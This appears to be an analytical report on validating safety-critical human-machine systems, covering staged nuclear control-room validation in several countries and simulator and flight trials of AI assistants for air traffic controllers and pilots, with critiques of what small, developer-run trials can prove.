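The 93% limit is stricter than the 90% that the assistant had to meet in its trials, to give the operator time to act before performance becomes unacceptable. It will cause occasional false alarms, but they are rare enough to accept for the sake of an early warning. If controllers check 95% of their alerts on average and receive 400 a month, the monthly figure will fall below 93% by chance about once every three years.

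An operator that reopens a question can keep the system running and bring back an earlier safeguard, such as using the assistant only in quiet hours, while it investigates. The NRC also wants plants to find out whether a failure is isolated or has a more general cause. One controller who stops checking alerts may need training, but if a whole shift stops, the operator should look at the tool and the workload.

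Some assumptions can fail without any incident or visible decline. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes a way to look for such failures throughout a system's life. Evaluators use two tools, a Design Characteristics Diagram and a What's Next Diagram, to examine how features of the design help people anticipate events and stay in control in different scenarios. From this they develop claims about how people will interact with the system, and they document the context in which each claim holds. They can repeat the process at set points to update the safety case, and use it between those points to detect signs that the safety case needs revision.

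For the alerting assistant, one claim might be that controllers can judge an alert quickly because their screens already show the aircraft's rate of climb. If the centre later hides climb rates to reduce clutter, that claim loses its support, even though the model is unchanged and nothing has gone wrong. The evaluators can catch this only if they hear about the new screen layout, so the centre's procedure for changing its displays should require someone to check the recorded claims first.

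## What have nuclear control rooms shown about validating in stages?

Nuclear projects have tested control rooms in stages since the 1990s and have often found faults years before the final test. They have not shown that a final test alone would have produced a less safe control room, because nobody has validated the same plant both ways. The projects' records are more informative about practical problems, such as unfinished simulators, designs that changed between tests and a shortage of fresh crews.

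### The final test in the United States

In the United States, the final test of a new control room is integrated system validation, and NUREG-0711 describes what the NRC expects of it.

The participants must be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, so that they resemble the people who will run the plant. The company may not pick its best crews, and it must exclude members of the design organisation and anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. It trains the crews until their performance is stable but does not rehearse the test scenarios with them.

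Scenarios range from normal operation to selected accidents more severe than the design basis, the set of accidents the plant must be able to withstand. Some create conditions known to cause mistakes, such as a rush of alarms after a long quiet period. Others are designed to provoke errors to see whether the crew recovers. The NRC warns companies not to fill the test with textbook accidents, or with scenarios that are easy to run or likely to end well.

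The validators measure the state of the plant, the crew's actions, their workload and their understanding of the situation. They also measure the effort of using the equipment itself, such as the time an operator spends searching for a display. The company decides in advance which measures will determine whether the design is validated (pass/fail) and which will help explain the result (diagnostic). The validators may work for the same company as the designers but must never have belonged to the design team.

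These rules support using a few weeks of simulator tests to infer how a system will perform over decades in a plant. O'Hara and colleagues based this inference on four kinds of validity. The simulator and crews must represent the real system, the measures must represent real performance, the test design must not bias the results, and the statistics must support the conclusion.

The NRC often has to judge a design before anyone can run the integrated validation test. It can review a test plan instead, but the plan must already specify the scenarios and the pass/fail measures. In one such review, the NRC lists two items for later inspection, the validation itself and a check that the finished control room matches the design that passed.

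### How a good crew hides a bad display

If evaluators record only the crew's result in the final test, the crew can easily mask a faulty part. Suppose a new display misleads each operator in three runs out of ten, and a crew of three fails only when it misleads all of them. If the operators err independently, the crew fails in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of runs. Twelve runs would then have a 72% chance of producing no crew failures, even though the display would have misled an operator about eleven times. Real operators sometimes talk each other into a mistake, so a real crew would probably fail more often than this, but the evaluators could still easily miss a very poor display.

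A bad display matters even if the crew can compensate for it, because compensating uses up attention. The crew may then have less to spare when one operator is on the telephone and a second display fails. In a paper for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 workshop, Thomas Elsner argued instead that a control room can count as validated if crews perform their tasks effectively and efficiently in every scenario. The reasoning is that the plant will also have a whole crew to compensate for a bad display.

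Diagnostic measures can expose some of these faults if the team records what each operator saw and did, but testing the display separately first is more direct.

### Fourteen years of tests in South Korea

The APR1400 is a South Korean reactor with a computerised control room. Its operators sit at workstations, use on-screen controls and procedures, and share a large display of the plant's condition. In older control rooms, operators walked between panels of dials and switches.

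The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency summarises a 2006 paper by Shin and colleagues that tied the tests to the reactor's milestones. A preliminary validation in 1998 looked for faults serious enough to stop the project. Validations 1 to 5 accompanied development and design certification between 2000 and 2003, and the fifth addressed issues raised by the regulator. Validations 6 and 7 and the final validation belonged to the construction stage, which the paper dated 2007 to 2010. The final validation was to support the operating licence.

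*A Study on a Trend of Human Error Types* (Lee, 2013) examined six rounds of APR1400 tests, the last two in 2012. The table counts the main errors Lee describes for each round. Knowledge-based mistakes result from not understanding the situation or the equipment well enough.

| Round | Crews | Main errors | Knowledge-based mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2001 | 3 | 5 | 2 | An operator missed the closing of a valve, because its symbol was hard to see and the alarm did not exist yet |
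| 2007 | 4 | 5 | 4 | A supervisor misread an on-screen procedure and followed the wrong branch |
| 2008 | 3 | 4 | 3 | An operator busy with other alarms overlooked an open valve, and the reactor shut down |
| 2011 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A supervisor skipped a step hidden on a scrolled page, and the emergency operation failed |
| 2012, last formal validation | 3 | 3 | 1 | An overloaded operator missed a water-tank alarm while following a procedure |
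| 2012, extra test with multiple failures | 2 | 1 | 1 | A supervisor chose the wrong procedure when the crew moved to the remote shutdown room |

The main errors fell from 1.7 per crew in the first round to 0.5 in the last. Lee attributes the decline in mistakes largely to operators getting used to the system and concludes that training matters. This is plausible because crews in the first four rounds had only about a week to adapt to the new control room, while those in 2012 were training for their licences. But the designers were also completing the alarms and procedures, some of the crews in 2011 had been through several earlier tests, and the scenarios changed. It is therefore impossible to tell from these counts how much of the decline came from better training and how much from better design.

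Some of the design changes clearly came from the tests. In 2007, new alarms flashed three times a second and cleared alarms flashed once a second. Operators found the two hard to tell apart, so in 2008 only new alarms flashed. Crews also complained repeatedly that important alarms got lost in a long list during emergencies. By 2011, the designers had given the most useful ones fixed positions on the large display.

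Other faults recurred. Confusing wording in the on-screen procedures contributed to errors in 2007, 2008 and 2012, although the wording was not always the same. Correcting one confusing phrase does not prevent the next, so a project that wants to prevent more of them has to review how it writes procedures.

The Korean tests are better evidence that testing in stages finds faults early than that it finds faults a final test would miss. Nearly all of Lee's examples come from crews working through whole scenarios in a simulator, much as they would in a final validation. A single test in 2012 might well have revealed the overlooked valve and the hidden step, but the project team would have learned about them years later.

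### Canada, the US-APWR and France

In Canada, a project to change a nuclear plant's shutdown system began with a walkthrough on a static mock-up, where a group of operators looked for major problems well before the design was complete. The project ended with operational trials in a full-scale training simulator, the only other testbed it needed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites a 2000 description of the programme as the largest validation effort in the Canadian nuclear industry up to then.

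Mitsubishi's US-APWR, a reactor for the American market, had a more elaborate plan. Its control room came from a Japanese design that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had already tested with Japanese operators on a prototype. The American programme nevertheless started with the basic design, in four steps:

- Phase 1a tested the basic American version of the control room.
- Phase 1b tested what phase 1a had left out, together with the changes made to correct its discrepancies.
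- Phase 2 developed and tested the full set of displays and controls for a standard plant.
- Phase 3 was to add any changes for a particular site and finish with a validation there.

An expert panel reviewed the discrepancies from phase 1b in a shared database. Both parts of phase 1 used the same methods, tools and experts, which makes it easier to tell whether a correction worked, but experts who overlook something in one round are likely to overlook it in the next. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *US-APWR Verification & Validation Implementation Plan* combines simulator data with questionnaires, interviews and recordings to avoid relying on one kind of evidence. No utility has built a US-APWR, so there was never a plant to test in phase 3.

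Validation work is often repeated from one country to the next. At the 2015 workshop, Robert Hall and Julie Reed said that designers had struggled to use foreign validation results to support acceptance in the United States, mainly because test objectives and standards differed between countries. Crews also differ, so a control room that suits a Japanese crew may not suit an American one that divides the work differently.

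Cecilia De la Garza told the workshop that the French utility EDF had run three preliminary and four final validations of the control room for a new reactor. The preliminary validations used mock-ups to test design principles and set rules for the detailed design, while the final ones used full-scale simulators. EDF agreed the programme with the regulator beforehand, which reduced the risk of a later dispute over its scope.

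A typical round has five to ten scenarios of three to four hours each, and EDF recommends at least three crews. All crews run the same scenarios, preferably in different orders. Four final rounds allow more scenarios and crews than one, and a problem found in the first round can still influence the second. The design can also change between rounds, so the team has to track which version each crew used.

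### Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3 is a Finnish reactor built by Areva and Siemens. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes its 2019 final validation. The supplier hired two outside firms to plan and run it, and preparations began in 2015.

Six licensed crews each worked through two of four scenarios in the full simulator, one per day, so three crews attempted each scenario. The scenarios were planned to last three to six hours. Besides the main event, crews had to deal with disturbances such as smoke in the control room, failed digital controls and requests from the grid operator.

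Three human-factors specialists and three simulator trainers compared the crews' actions with the expected actions, which the validators had worked out beforehand from the operating manual. The operators rated their workload every 20 minutes. At three points in each scenario, the simulation stopped and the operators left the room to answer questions about the plant, their own next task and their colleagues' tasks.

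To succeed, a crew had to avoid making the event worse, damaging major equipment or causing a significant delay. It also had to detect and correct any serious error. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, used the results when judging whether the plant was ready to operate, before allowing the first fuel loading.

Three runs of a scenario are enough to expose a common problem but not a rare one. If all three crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The validators therefore had to rely heavily on what they saw the crews do and why the crews did it.

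One criterion could also have hidden faults in individual displays. The validators counted the crew as understanding the situation if at least one member understood it and could act accordingly. This is a sensible test of whether the crew can operate safely, but a display that confused two out of three operators would pass unless the validators examined each operator's answers.

Some of the measures also caused problems. When operators were asked about their "next task", one might name a valve and another a planned rise in power. Both answers were correct, but the validators could not easily tell whether the two operators understood the work in the same way. In another scenario, a telephone call was supposed to persuade the crew to evacuate the control room. The call did not convey the danger consistently, so some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others not at all, and the scenario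 partly tested the call itself.

To catch such problems, the NRC asks for a pilot study before the final test, with different participants.

### Unfinished simulators and changing designs

In a staged programme, the simulator often has to be ready before the design is finished. During the 2007 APR1400 tests, the reactor operator, turbine operator and supervisor could be on different pages of the same procedure because the software did not yet synchronise their screens. If a crew loses its place under those conditions, the cause may be a real weakness in the design or only a function that has not been added yet.

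Some specialists at the 2015 workshop worried that projects enter the final test too early. They suggested waiting until the simulator can run every scenario, the procedures are ready and the crews have finished training. De la Garza recommended checking every scenario on the simulator beforehand, preparing spare scenarios and scheduling time to repeat failed runs. These precautions cost less than sending three crews home because the simulator has crashed.

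Plants already in operation have a related problem. According to NS Energy, EDF updated the training simulator at Tricastin in France only after upgrading half of the site's reactors. One simulator could not match both the old and the new control rooms, so training was only partly representative. A team that used such a simulator for validation would have to check which version of the control room it reproduced.

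A regulator's decision can also change the design. The APR1400's designers wanted one type of on-screen control for both safety equipment and ordinary equipment. During certification, the reviewers required any control that operated safety equipment to meet the same standard as that equipment, so the designers separated the two kinds of control. According to *Human Factors Engineering Suitability Verification of APR1400 Soft Control and Safety Console* (2003), the project then needed a new evaluation. This evaluation also covered a safety console that the project had not tested during development because it seemed too similar to older equipment to need a test.

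This is a strong reason to involve the regulator before the first expensive simulator trial. Good results with the original controls could not show how operators would manage with two separate systems, or whether they would use the wrong one in an emergency.

### Finding crews and independent testers

Staged validation uses up crews, and a new plant has few trained operators to begin with. The NRC doesn't allow anyone who has taken part in earlier evaluations to take part in the final test. If EDF had used three new crews for each of its seven validations, it would have needed 21 crews, while the whole final test at Olkiluoto 3 used six.

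EDF generally uses experienced operators from other plants for preliminary tests and, where possible, saves the new plant's crews for the final ones. This seems the best available compromise, but these operators bring habits from their old control rooms. In the first APR1400 tests, two errors occurred because operators expected an alarm their old control room would have given. Such errors show what retraining must cover, but they can make a new design look worse than it is.

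Independent testers are also scarce. In *CPS-centered HFE V&V Results for Shin-Kori Units 5&6*, Kim and Sung describe a programme based on NUREG-0711 for two later APR1400 reactors. A presentation by Sung reports tests of the reactors' on-screen procedures with two crews in 2020 and 2021. Experts in operations and human factors evaluated the crews, and the designer of the procedure system also took part. The tests covered 14 issues that the team expected after design changes and one discrepancy left over from a preliminary validation in 2016.

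Someone evidently kept a record of that discrepancy for at least four years, which is how a postponed question should be handled. The designer's presence is harder to judge, because a designer can explain why the software behaved oddly and spot a fault that others would miss, but may also excuse a failure as something the next version will fix.

Workshop participants asked whether it would be enough for testers not to defend their own designs. That might be enough for an early test if someone else sets the criteria and records the results. De la Garza's advice to involve designers in choosing scenarios needs a similar safeguard. Designers know where the design is complicated, but they may not think of situations they failed to design for, so an independent team should add scenarios.

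### The missing comparison

Shin and colleagues believed that the APR1400's staged tests gave the project more time to solve problems and increased confidence in the design. They are probably right about the extra time, since designers can't correct a fault before they know about it. The effect on safety is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how the same control room would have turned out with only a final test.

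Comparing different plants would not settle whether validating in stages helps. A company that pays for seven preliminary tests may also hire better designers, write clearer procedures and train its crews for longer. Accidents are too rare to use as a measure, and counts of discrepancies are unreliable because a team that looks harder for them will usually find more.

Projects could still collect better evidence without building two control rooms. For each discrepancy, the team could record the stage at which they found it, the cost of correcting it and whether the crew's overall result would have revealed it. A second team, unaware of the faults already found in an early version of the simulator, could run the final scenarios on a saved copy of that version. Any of those faults that the second team missed would be direct evidence that final tests can miss problems. None of the programmes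 above reports such a trial, which would need more crews when they are already hard to find.

### Guidance from an AI

Experiments with AI support in control rooms also have trouble separating one part from the rest. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of guidance in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Each had an hour of training and an hour to handle three equipment failures.

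| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In no order of importance | Paper procedures |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | Paper procedures |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | On-screen procedures |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | On-screen procedures and AI suggestions |

Group 1 reacted more slowly than the others and often had to guess which alarm mattered most. In group 4, many participants ignored the AI and followed the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read a procedure properly. Others tried to follow both, thought the two disagreed and stopped using the AI. Several didn't notice the AI's suggestions straight away, and some skipped important steps while following them.

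If a participant in group 4 brings the plant under control, the AI may have helped, had no effect or got in the way. An experimenter who records only the outcome could credit the AI with a success that came from the procedures. To separate the AI's effect from that of the procedures, the experimenter has to log which suggestions each person saw and followed, and deliberately include some wrong ones. Running a few scenarios with the on-screen procedures switched off would show what the AI contributes alone, although no plant should operate that way.

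The experiment also shows how a correction can fail. The button that closed a window and the one that shut down the plant originally had the same colours, and a participant pressed the wrong one. The researchers made the shutdown button blue, but the close button was also blue, and another participant shut down the plant by mistake. A quick check of the new screen with a few users would probably have caught the problem.

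Students with an hour's training are poor substitutes for licensed operators in a study of trust. An experienced operator may reject a bad suggestion that a student would accept, or ignore a good one because the old procedure has always worked. The next stage would need trained crews, several weeks of use and an AI that is sometimes wrong.

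## What happened when AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers were tested?

Aviation researchers have tested AI assistants with licensed pilots and controllers, mostly in simulators. The users generally liked the assistants and found faults in the displays that designers could correct. But most trials had three to eight participants, the developers usually ran them, and the results provide little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

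### How the runway assistant works

The best-documented example is HAIKU's runway assistant, officially the Intelligent Sequence Assistant. Its developers built it for the tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. Controllers usually work out the order of landings and take-offs in their heads, using their screens and their experience of how long aircraft take to land or taxi. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the assistant calculates its own order.

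First, a machine-learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. It uses XGBoost, a common method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. The developers trained one version for each landing direction. The training simulations covered 1,000 hours and about 10,000 landings, according to Stroeve and colleagues.

An optimisation program that uses no machine learning then looks for the flight order that lets the last aircraft use the runway as early as possible. The program has to respect limits supplied by Alicante's controllers and a set time between flights, which the user can adjust.

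Even when its optimisation is correct, the program can put flights in the wrong order if a predicted landing time is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the runway needs 90 seconds between flights. One aircraft will land in 60 seconds and another in 240, so a waiting departure can take off at 150. The second arrival then speeds up, and the model predicts that it will land at 200. A take-off at 150 would now be only 50 seconds ahead of it, so the program moves the departure behind both arrivals, to 290. If the new prediction is wrong and the aircraft lands at 240, the departure cannot leave until 330 and has waited an extra 180 seconds unnecessarily. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the model still predicts 240 when the aircraft will really land at 200, the program leaves the departure in front, and the arriving crew may have to abandon their landing.

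Each flight has an electronic strip on the controller's screen. When the order changes, the position numbers blink, a magenta box marks the change, and an arrow shows which way the aircraft has moved. Fixed rules generate a written explanation. The designers planned the explanations around construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about near things in detail and distant things more abstractly. They started with six levels of detail and kept four.

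| Level | What the controller can see | When | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for it | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

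At 40 flights an hour, the runway handles one every 90 seconds, so a Level 3 explanation could take up two-thirds of the time between flights. In busy periods controllers will mostly see Level 2, so its wording is important. The example from Venditti and colleagues gives the expected time of each flight and names the aircraft that is now first. The example from Stroeve and colleagues names the cause, an aircraft approaching too fast, which is more useful because a controller can check the speed on the radar.

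### Accepting a suggestion by acting on it

The controller has no button for accepting or rejecting a new order. Suppose the assistant moves a British Airways arrival ahead of a KLM departure. A controller who agrees lets the British Airways aircraft land first. One who disagrees clicks on the KLM flight and clears it for take-off by radio, and the assistant restores the old order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen.

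This saves work when the tower is busy, but it makes the assistant harder to test. A controller who checks the new order and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who follows the list without noticing the change. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean the suggestions are good or that nobody is checking them. To tell the difference, a test team would have to track where controllers look, or pause the simulation and ask them why the order changed.

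In the review against HAIKU's question set, the designers said that the assistant would also blink and show an exclamation mark if a controller did something potentially unsafe. Controllers later asked for a clearer explanation of both signals, which is understandable because blinking can mean either a new suggestion or a possible mistake.

### From focus groups to the tower simulator

The developers began with focus groups of tower controllers and supervisors, who helped decide which tasks the assistant should have. They then showed controllers still pictures of the display in normal traffic, heavy traffic, bad weather and emergencies. These sessions led to requirements for message length, colour use and interaction speed. When the first prototype was ready, controllers did sequencing exercises and the team compared their answers with the assistant's.

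Before the second round, six people spent a day looking for hazards. They were a chairman, a secretary, the assistant's product owner and three controllers who had used the assistant in the first main simulation. They asked what would happen if each step of the work was done too late, not done at all or done differently from the plan.

The group considered a false alarm more serious than a missed problem. If the assistant fails to spot a fast arrival, controllers handle it as they do today, though perhaps a little late if they have come to rely on the assistant. An unnecessary change to the order can create a dangerous sequence and damage the trust of both pilots and controllers. The group also worried that one change might set off another and keep the order shifting in heavy traffic. One remedy was to limit each change to three strips.

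To address acceptance by default, the group also recommended considering a short delay before a new order took effect and a function for accepting or rejecting it. The later prototype still has no accept-or-reject function. Adding one would make a test much easier to interpret, but it would also give controllers an extra click at their busiest moments. A reasonable compromise would be to require controllers to accept or reject a change only when it puts a departure in front of an arrival, where a mistaken prediction is most dangerous.

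By the end of the day, the controllers and the product owner felt they could compensate for the assistant's possible failures. This was a prediction by people who already knew the tool and had just spent hours thinking about how it could go wrong. A colleague on an ordinary shift would have neither advantage. The group had no data scientist, so it considered only what controllers would see and do, and postponed looking at faults inside the software.

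### The 2025 simulator trial

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers tried the improved prototype, one at a time, in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. The five men and three women were 23 to 48 years old and had worked as controllers for 3 to 17 years, with an average of 8.7. Each learned to use the assistant, which ran on a laptop, and then worked through a long scenario that included a period with 40 flights an hour. Using the assistant was optional.

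The results came from interviews held after each session, with questions based on EASA's guidance. The table gives four of the objectives.

| Objective | What the controllers said |
|---|---|
| Recognise a poor order and suggest a better one | Some thought it adapted well when pilots did not follow instructions; others gave no specific opinion |
| Keep working when the controller changes the order | All said it adapted appropriately |
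| Explain the order and any changes to it | They found the explanations clear and helpful |
| Give explanations with minimal delay | Mostly satisfactory, but some wanted more time to react |

Stroeve and colleagues' conclusion that the simulation validated the assistant effectively is generous. Interviews are useful for discovering that an explanation arrives too late for comfort, but they don't reliably establish whether the assistant recognises bad orders, especially when some of the controllers had nothing specific to say about it. The team could have measured this directly by having experienced controllers judge a sample of the assistant's suggestions without knowing where they came from.

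Making the assistant optional was realistic, since controllers could also ignore it in a real tower. But if they stopped using it when traffic was heaviest, that leaves a gap in the evidence. Stroeve and colleagues do not report how often each controller followed the assistant's suggestions.

The controllers liked the assistant more as a safety net that drew attention to possible conflicts than as a way to make better use of the runway, which was its main purpose. They found it rather conservative and sometimes inefficient, partly because each of them likes to work with different margins. The assessment rates its effect on efficiency as neutral.

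The next trial should therefore test the tool as a safety net, by counting the conflicts it misses and the false alarms it raises, and by finding out whether controllers become less watchful because they expect a warning. Counting flights and delays is a way to test a tool meant to improve runway use.

The team's changes after the first round included turning the early prototype into a real-time tool, improving its display and removing explanation levels that controllers did not need. The second round led to more proposals, including shorter explanations, symbols in place of text, faster recalculation and sounds for critical warnings. The project's managers accepted many of them, but Stroeve and colleagues describe no further trial. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether a warning sound would help in a tower where the radio is already busy.

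### What remained open at TRL 5–6

Venditti and colleagues expected the assistant to reach technology readiness level 6 by the end of 2025. Stroeve and colleagues later decided that it had completed level 5 but not level 6. It had been tested in the kind of simulation that level 6 requires, but the results showed that it needed too many changes. This is the right way to use the scale, because a project shouldn't move up just for being tested in a better simulator.

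The most important open question was whether controllers would notice if the assistant put aircraft in the wrong order. Other open questions concerned conditions that the trials had left out. One expert, helped by a moderator, went through a safety checklist of 108 questions in less than two hours. The answers showed that nobody had yet analysed how the assistant would handle an aircraft short of fuel or a hijacking, and possibly not military activity either. An aircraft short of fuel may need to land at once, even if a different order would make better use of the runway. The checklist took far less time than the simulation, which took months, so there is a good case for running such a checklist before choosing the simulator scenarios.

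Loss of skill was another open question. Some controllers suggested using the assistant only part of the time, to stay in practice. A director at the air traffic organisation that helped develop it also called skill loss the most pressing subject for research. The interviewer asked the director to imagine that two aircraft had nearly collided on the runway while the assistant was in use. The director expected the organisation to relieve the controller, save the AI's records and suspend the system while specialists checked it. Service would resume quickly, probably with fewer flights.

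That plan depends on having controllers who can still manage the traffic unaided. The organisation would switch off the tool just after a frightening incident, when its staff might not have worked a busy day without it for years. A trial could test whether they would cope fairly easily, by withdrawing the assistant halfway through a busy simulator session. The test would be more informative with controllers who had used the tool for months, but there are no such controllers before live use.

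### HAIKU's other assistants

HAIKU developed six assistants. Four of them were for people who fly aircraft or direct traffic, and these differed greatly in maturity.

| Assistant | EASA level | TRL | What performed the AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway order | 2A | 5–6 | Landing-time model and optimisation program |
| Startled pilot | 1B | 5 | Working prototype, with a hidden person detecting startle in an early trial |
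| Rerouting | 2A/2B | 4 | Machine-learning prototype |
| City drone traffic | 3A | 2 | A hidden person |

Besides highlighting instruments, the startle assistant makes the cockpit lighting pulse gently to guide the pilot towards one breath every ten seconds (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Assistant in Aviation*). A wristband imitates a calm heartbeat of 60 beats a minute, and a score on the screen shows how well the pilot is monitoring the flight. The five pilots who tried the early prototype responded positively and found it transparent.

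Their approval does not show whether any of these features helps, or which ones do. A startled pilot might recover just as quickly with the highlighting alone, and a pulsing light could even distract them. The obvious next step is to measure how long pilots take to regain control of the situation with no assistance, with one feature and with all of them.

The rerouting assistant helps a crew choose another airport when bad weather or a closure blocks the planned one. It considers factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections, and the crew can negotiate with it. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, licensed pilots took part in simulations with HAIKU's cockpit prototypes. Stroeve and colleagues rejected the rerouting assistant as a test case, partly because key aspects were commercially confidential, which will make it harder for outsiders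 to judge than the others. Pilots said that an earlier rerouting assistant, from a project called HARVIS, sometimes added to their workload by displaying too much data.

Linköping University's *HAIKU* describes the drone assistant as helping with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and unusual situations. HAIKU used a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. This was a sensible way to explore an idea at technology readiness level (TRL) 2, but the method suits this assistant less well than most, because a machine directing drone swarms might make decisions faster than a person could imitate. The trial could show what information a human coordinator wants, but it could hardly show whether the coordinator can keep up with a machine working at that speed.

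### Cockpit trials with a comparison

Some other cockpit studies compared pilots with and without an assistant, and their results are more mixed than one would expect from the interviews. Causse and colleagues review several of these studies.

Another version of HARVIS monitors an aircraft's approach and advises the pilot to abandon the landing if the speed or descent is too far from normal. Seven professional pilots flew approaches with and without it in an A320 simulator. With HARVIS, they made significantly better and more timely decisions about whether to continue, but their overall mental workload did not fall significantly.

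An assistant called FETA tracks the pilot's eyes and says, for example, "check speed" if the pilot goes too long without looking at the airspeed. The researchers first recorded 16 experienced pilots to learn what normal scanning looks like. Five other pilots then tried FETA and looked more at the instruments it monitored. In difficult scenarios they also tended to hold their heading more accurately, but in easy ones their workload rose slightly and they strayed further from the right speed.

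Averaging over all the scenarios could have hidden this pattern. The pattern also suggests that the assistant would work better if it stayed quiet when the pilot is coping. Later researchers did something similar by taking the aircraft's actual flight data into account, which greatly reduced unnecessary alerts.

AdaptiveCoPilot measures activity in the pilot's brain with infrared light and adjusts its visual, spoken and written guidance accordingly. Eight licensed pilots used it in a virtual-reality cockpit during preflight procedures. The researchers compared it with a baseline and with guidance that changed at random, which helped them check whether any improvement came from responding to the pilot's mental state or just from the extra guidance. Pilots finished faster with the adaptive version and spent more of their time in what the researchers considered the best state for memory and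 perception. However, preflight checks are fairly forgiving, and pilots might find the system less welcome in an emergency such as an engine fire.

### CODA, from TRL 1 to TRL 2

CODA, a European project funded through the air traffic research programme SESAR, explored how an AI could share work with an en-route controller, who directs aircraft between airports. The system predicts the controller's upcoming tasks and mental state, and proposes handing some flights to the AI before the controller becomes overloaded. The project ran from September 2023 to February 2026 and tested the idea in three steps, which took it from technology readiness level (TRL) 1 to TRL 2.

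CORDIS reports that the first step was a workshop on the concept with interested organisations. A workshop can show whether controllers would object to a machine reading their brain activity, but it can't test whether the machine reads that activity correctly.

CODA's *Validation Exercise 2* (2025) describes a small simulation in Madrid in November 2024. Controllers worked at a single position with simulated traffic over part of Spain, while someone at a second station played the pilots. The team recorded brain activity, heart rate and the skin's electrical response, and used questionnaires on fatigue and stress. The scenarios varied the controllers' workload, fatigue and stress so that the team could adjust its prediction models before anyone relied on them.

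The last step, in March 2025, combined the parts. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that four controllers from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, took part. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, eased off after a busy period in another, and had two sharp peaks in a third. At the lower level of autonomy, controllers had to approve each transfer of flights to the AI. At the higher level, the system transferred the flights itself and controllers could take them back. Yellow circles marked the aircraft the AI was managing.

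The team reported better vigilance and awareness of the situation, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft in peak traffic. But mental workload, which CODA was largely meant to control, did not change significantly. Bonelli's explanation is that the controllers were still learning the system and had to monitor the aircraft they had handed over.

The effort of learning should fade with practice, but the effort of monitoring will remain as long as controllers are responsible for what the AI does. If monitoring is the main cause, CODA may replace one kind of work with another. Running the same scenarios again after a few weeks of practice would help distinguish the two causes.

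Other accounts of the project are more positive. CODA's news summary lists workload among the improvements, and Causse and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CODA, write that it can effectively balance workload. Someone reading only these accounts would think that CODA had achieved its main aim. The slides are probably the most reliable source, since they include the unwelcome result and a possible explanation for it.

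CODA also had difficulty predicting mental states. Its predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. CODA is supposed to act before a problem develops. If its prediction of vigilance hardly changes, it will not respond when a bored controller stops paying attention, and handing more flights to the AI could make that controller more bored.

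The AI tools that would eventually take over the flights were outside the project's scope, so the trial mainly tested when and how to share the work, and much less whether an AI could do its part. This is one reason CODA was still only at TRL 2 after a realistic simulation, while the runway assistant had reached TRL 5 with a comparable kind of testbed.

### Assessing an AI as if it were a trainee

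In Britain, Project Bluebird tests AI agents that direct simulated traffic themselves. The first trials of these agents failed for lack of processing power. Instructors who train human controllers assess the agents, and they can recognise an instruction that is technically safe but leaves a colleague with problems to resolve, without needing to understand the software.

Passing a limited number of exercises may be weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a trainee. Instructors know from experience that a person who handles those exercises well will usually handle similar ones sensibly, but an AI may do well in every exercise and then fail a slightly different one that no trainee would find hard. The agents probably need many more exercises than a person would, including some that look too easy to be worth testing. The AI also does the controller's job in these exercises, so a good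 mark is little evidence of how well it would work beside a controller.

### Into the air

One assistant has already moved from simulator tests to flight tests. In May 2025, a European project called DARWIN tested a digital co-pilot in a four-seat light aircraft near Gorizia, Italy. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the trials with Honeywell, Eurocontrol and the aircraft maker Pipistrel. Four test pilots made four flights with simulated emergencies, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*.

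Real flight adds noise, turbulence, radio traffic and some danger. Four flights are enough to show that the equipment works under those conditions, and may reveal that a display is awkward to use. But a test pilot's job is to expect faults in new equipment, so test pilots are less likely than other pilots to trust an assistant too much. Airline pilots late in a day of several flights would be a harder test of that risk.

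None of these trials placed an assistant beside controllers handling live traffic. The contrail flights over the Atlantic use AI forecasts with real aircraft, but these only predict where contrails will form, and controllers keep the aircraft apart as usual. A natural next step for the runway assistant would be shadow mode, where its landing predictions could run on Alicante's real traffic for a few months without any controller seeing them. This would settle the question of winds and military aircraft without putting anyone at risk.

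### How much small trials can prove

With only four participants, it is hard to distinguish a real improvement from luck. If CODA had no effect and each controller was equally likely to do better or worse with it, all four would still do better in one trial out of 16. Researchers usually accept such a chance result in no more than one trial out of 20. The team can learn more by measuring how much each controller improves or by repeating the scenarios, but the extra data would still come from the same four people. Controllers who agree to spend a week with an experimental AI may also be more curious about it than their colleagues.

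The developers' involvement is another problem, and a larger trial would not remove it. HAIKU's partners built the runway assistant and also ran its trials, and users may be politer about a tool when the person asking helped to make it. Having an outsider conduct the interviews would cost very little. One of the three people who later assessed the assistant, Barry Kirwan, had written HAIKU's question set, though the assessors still held the assistant back from the next level.

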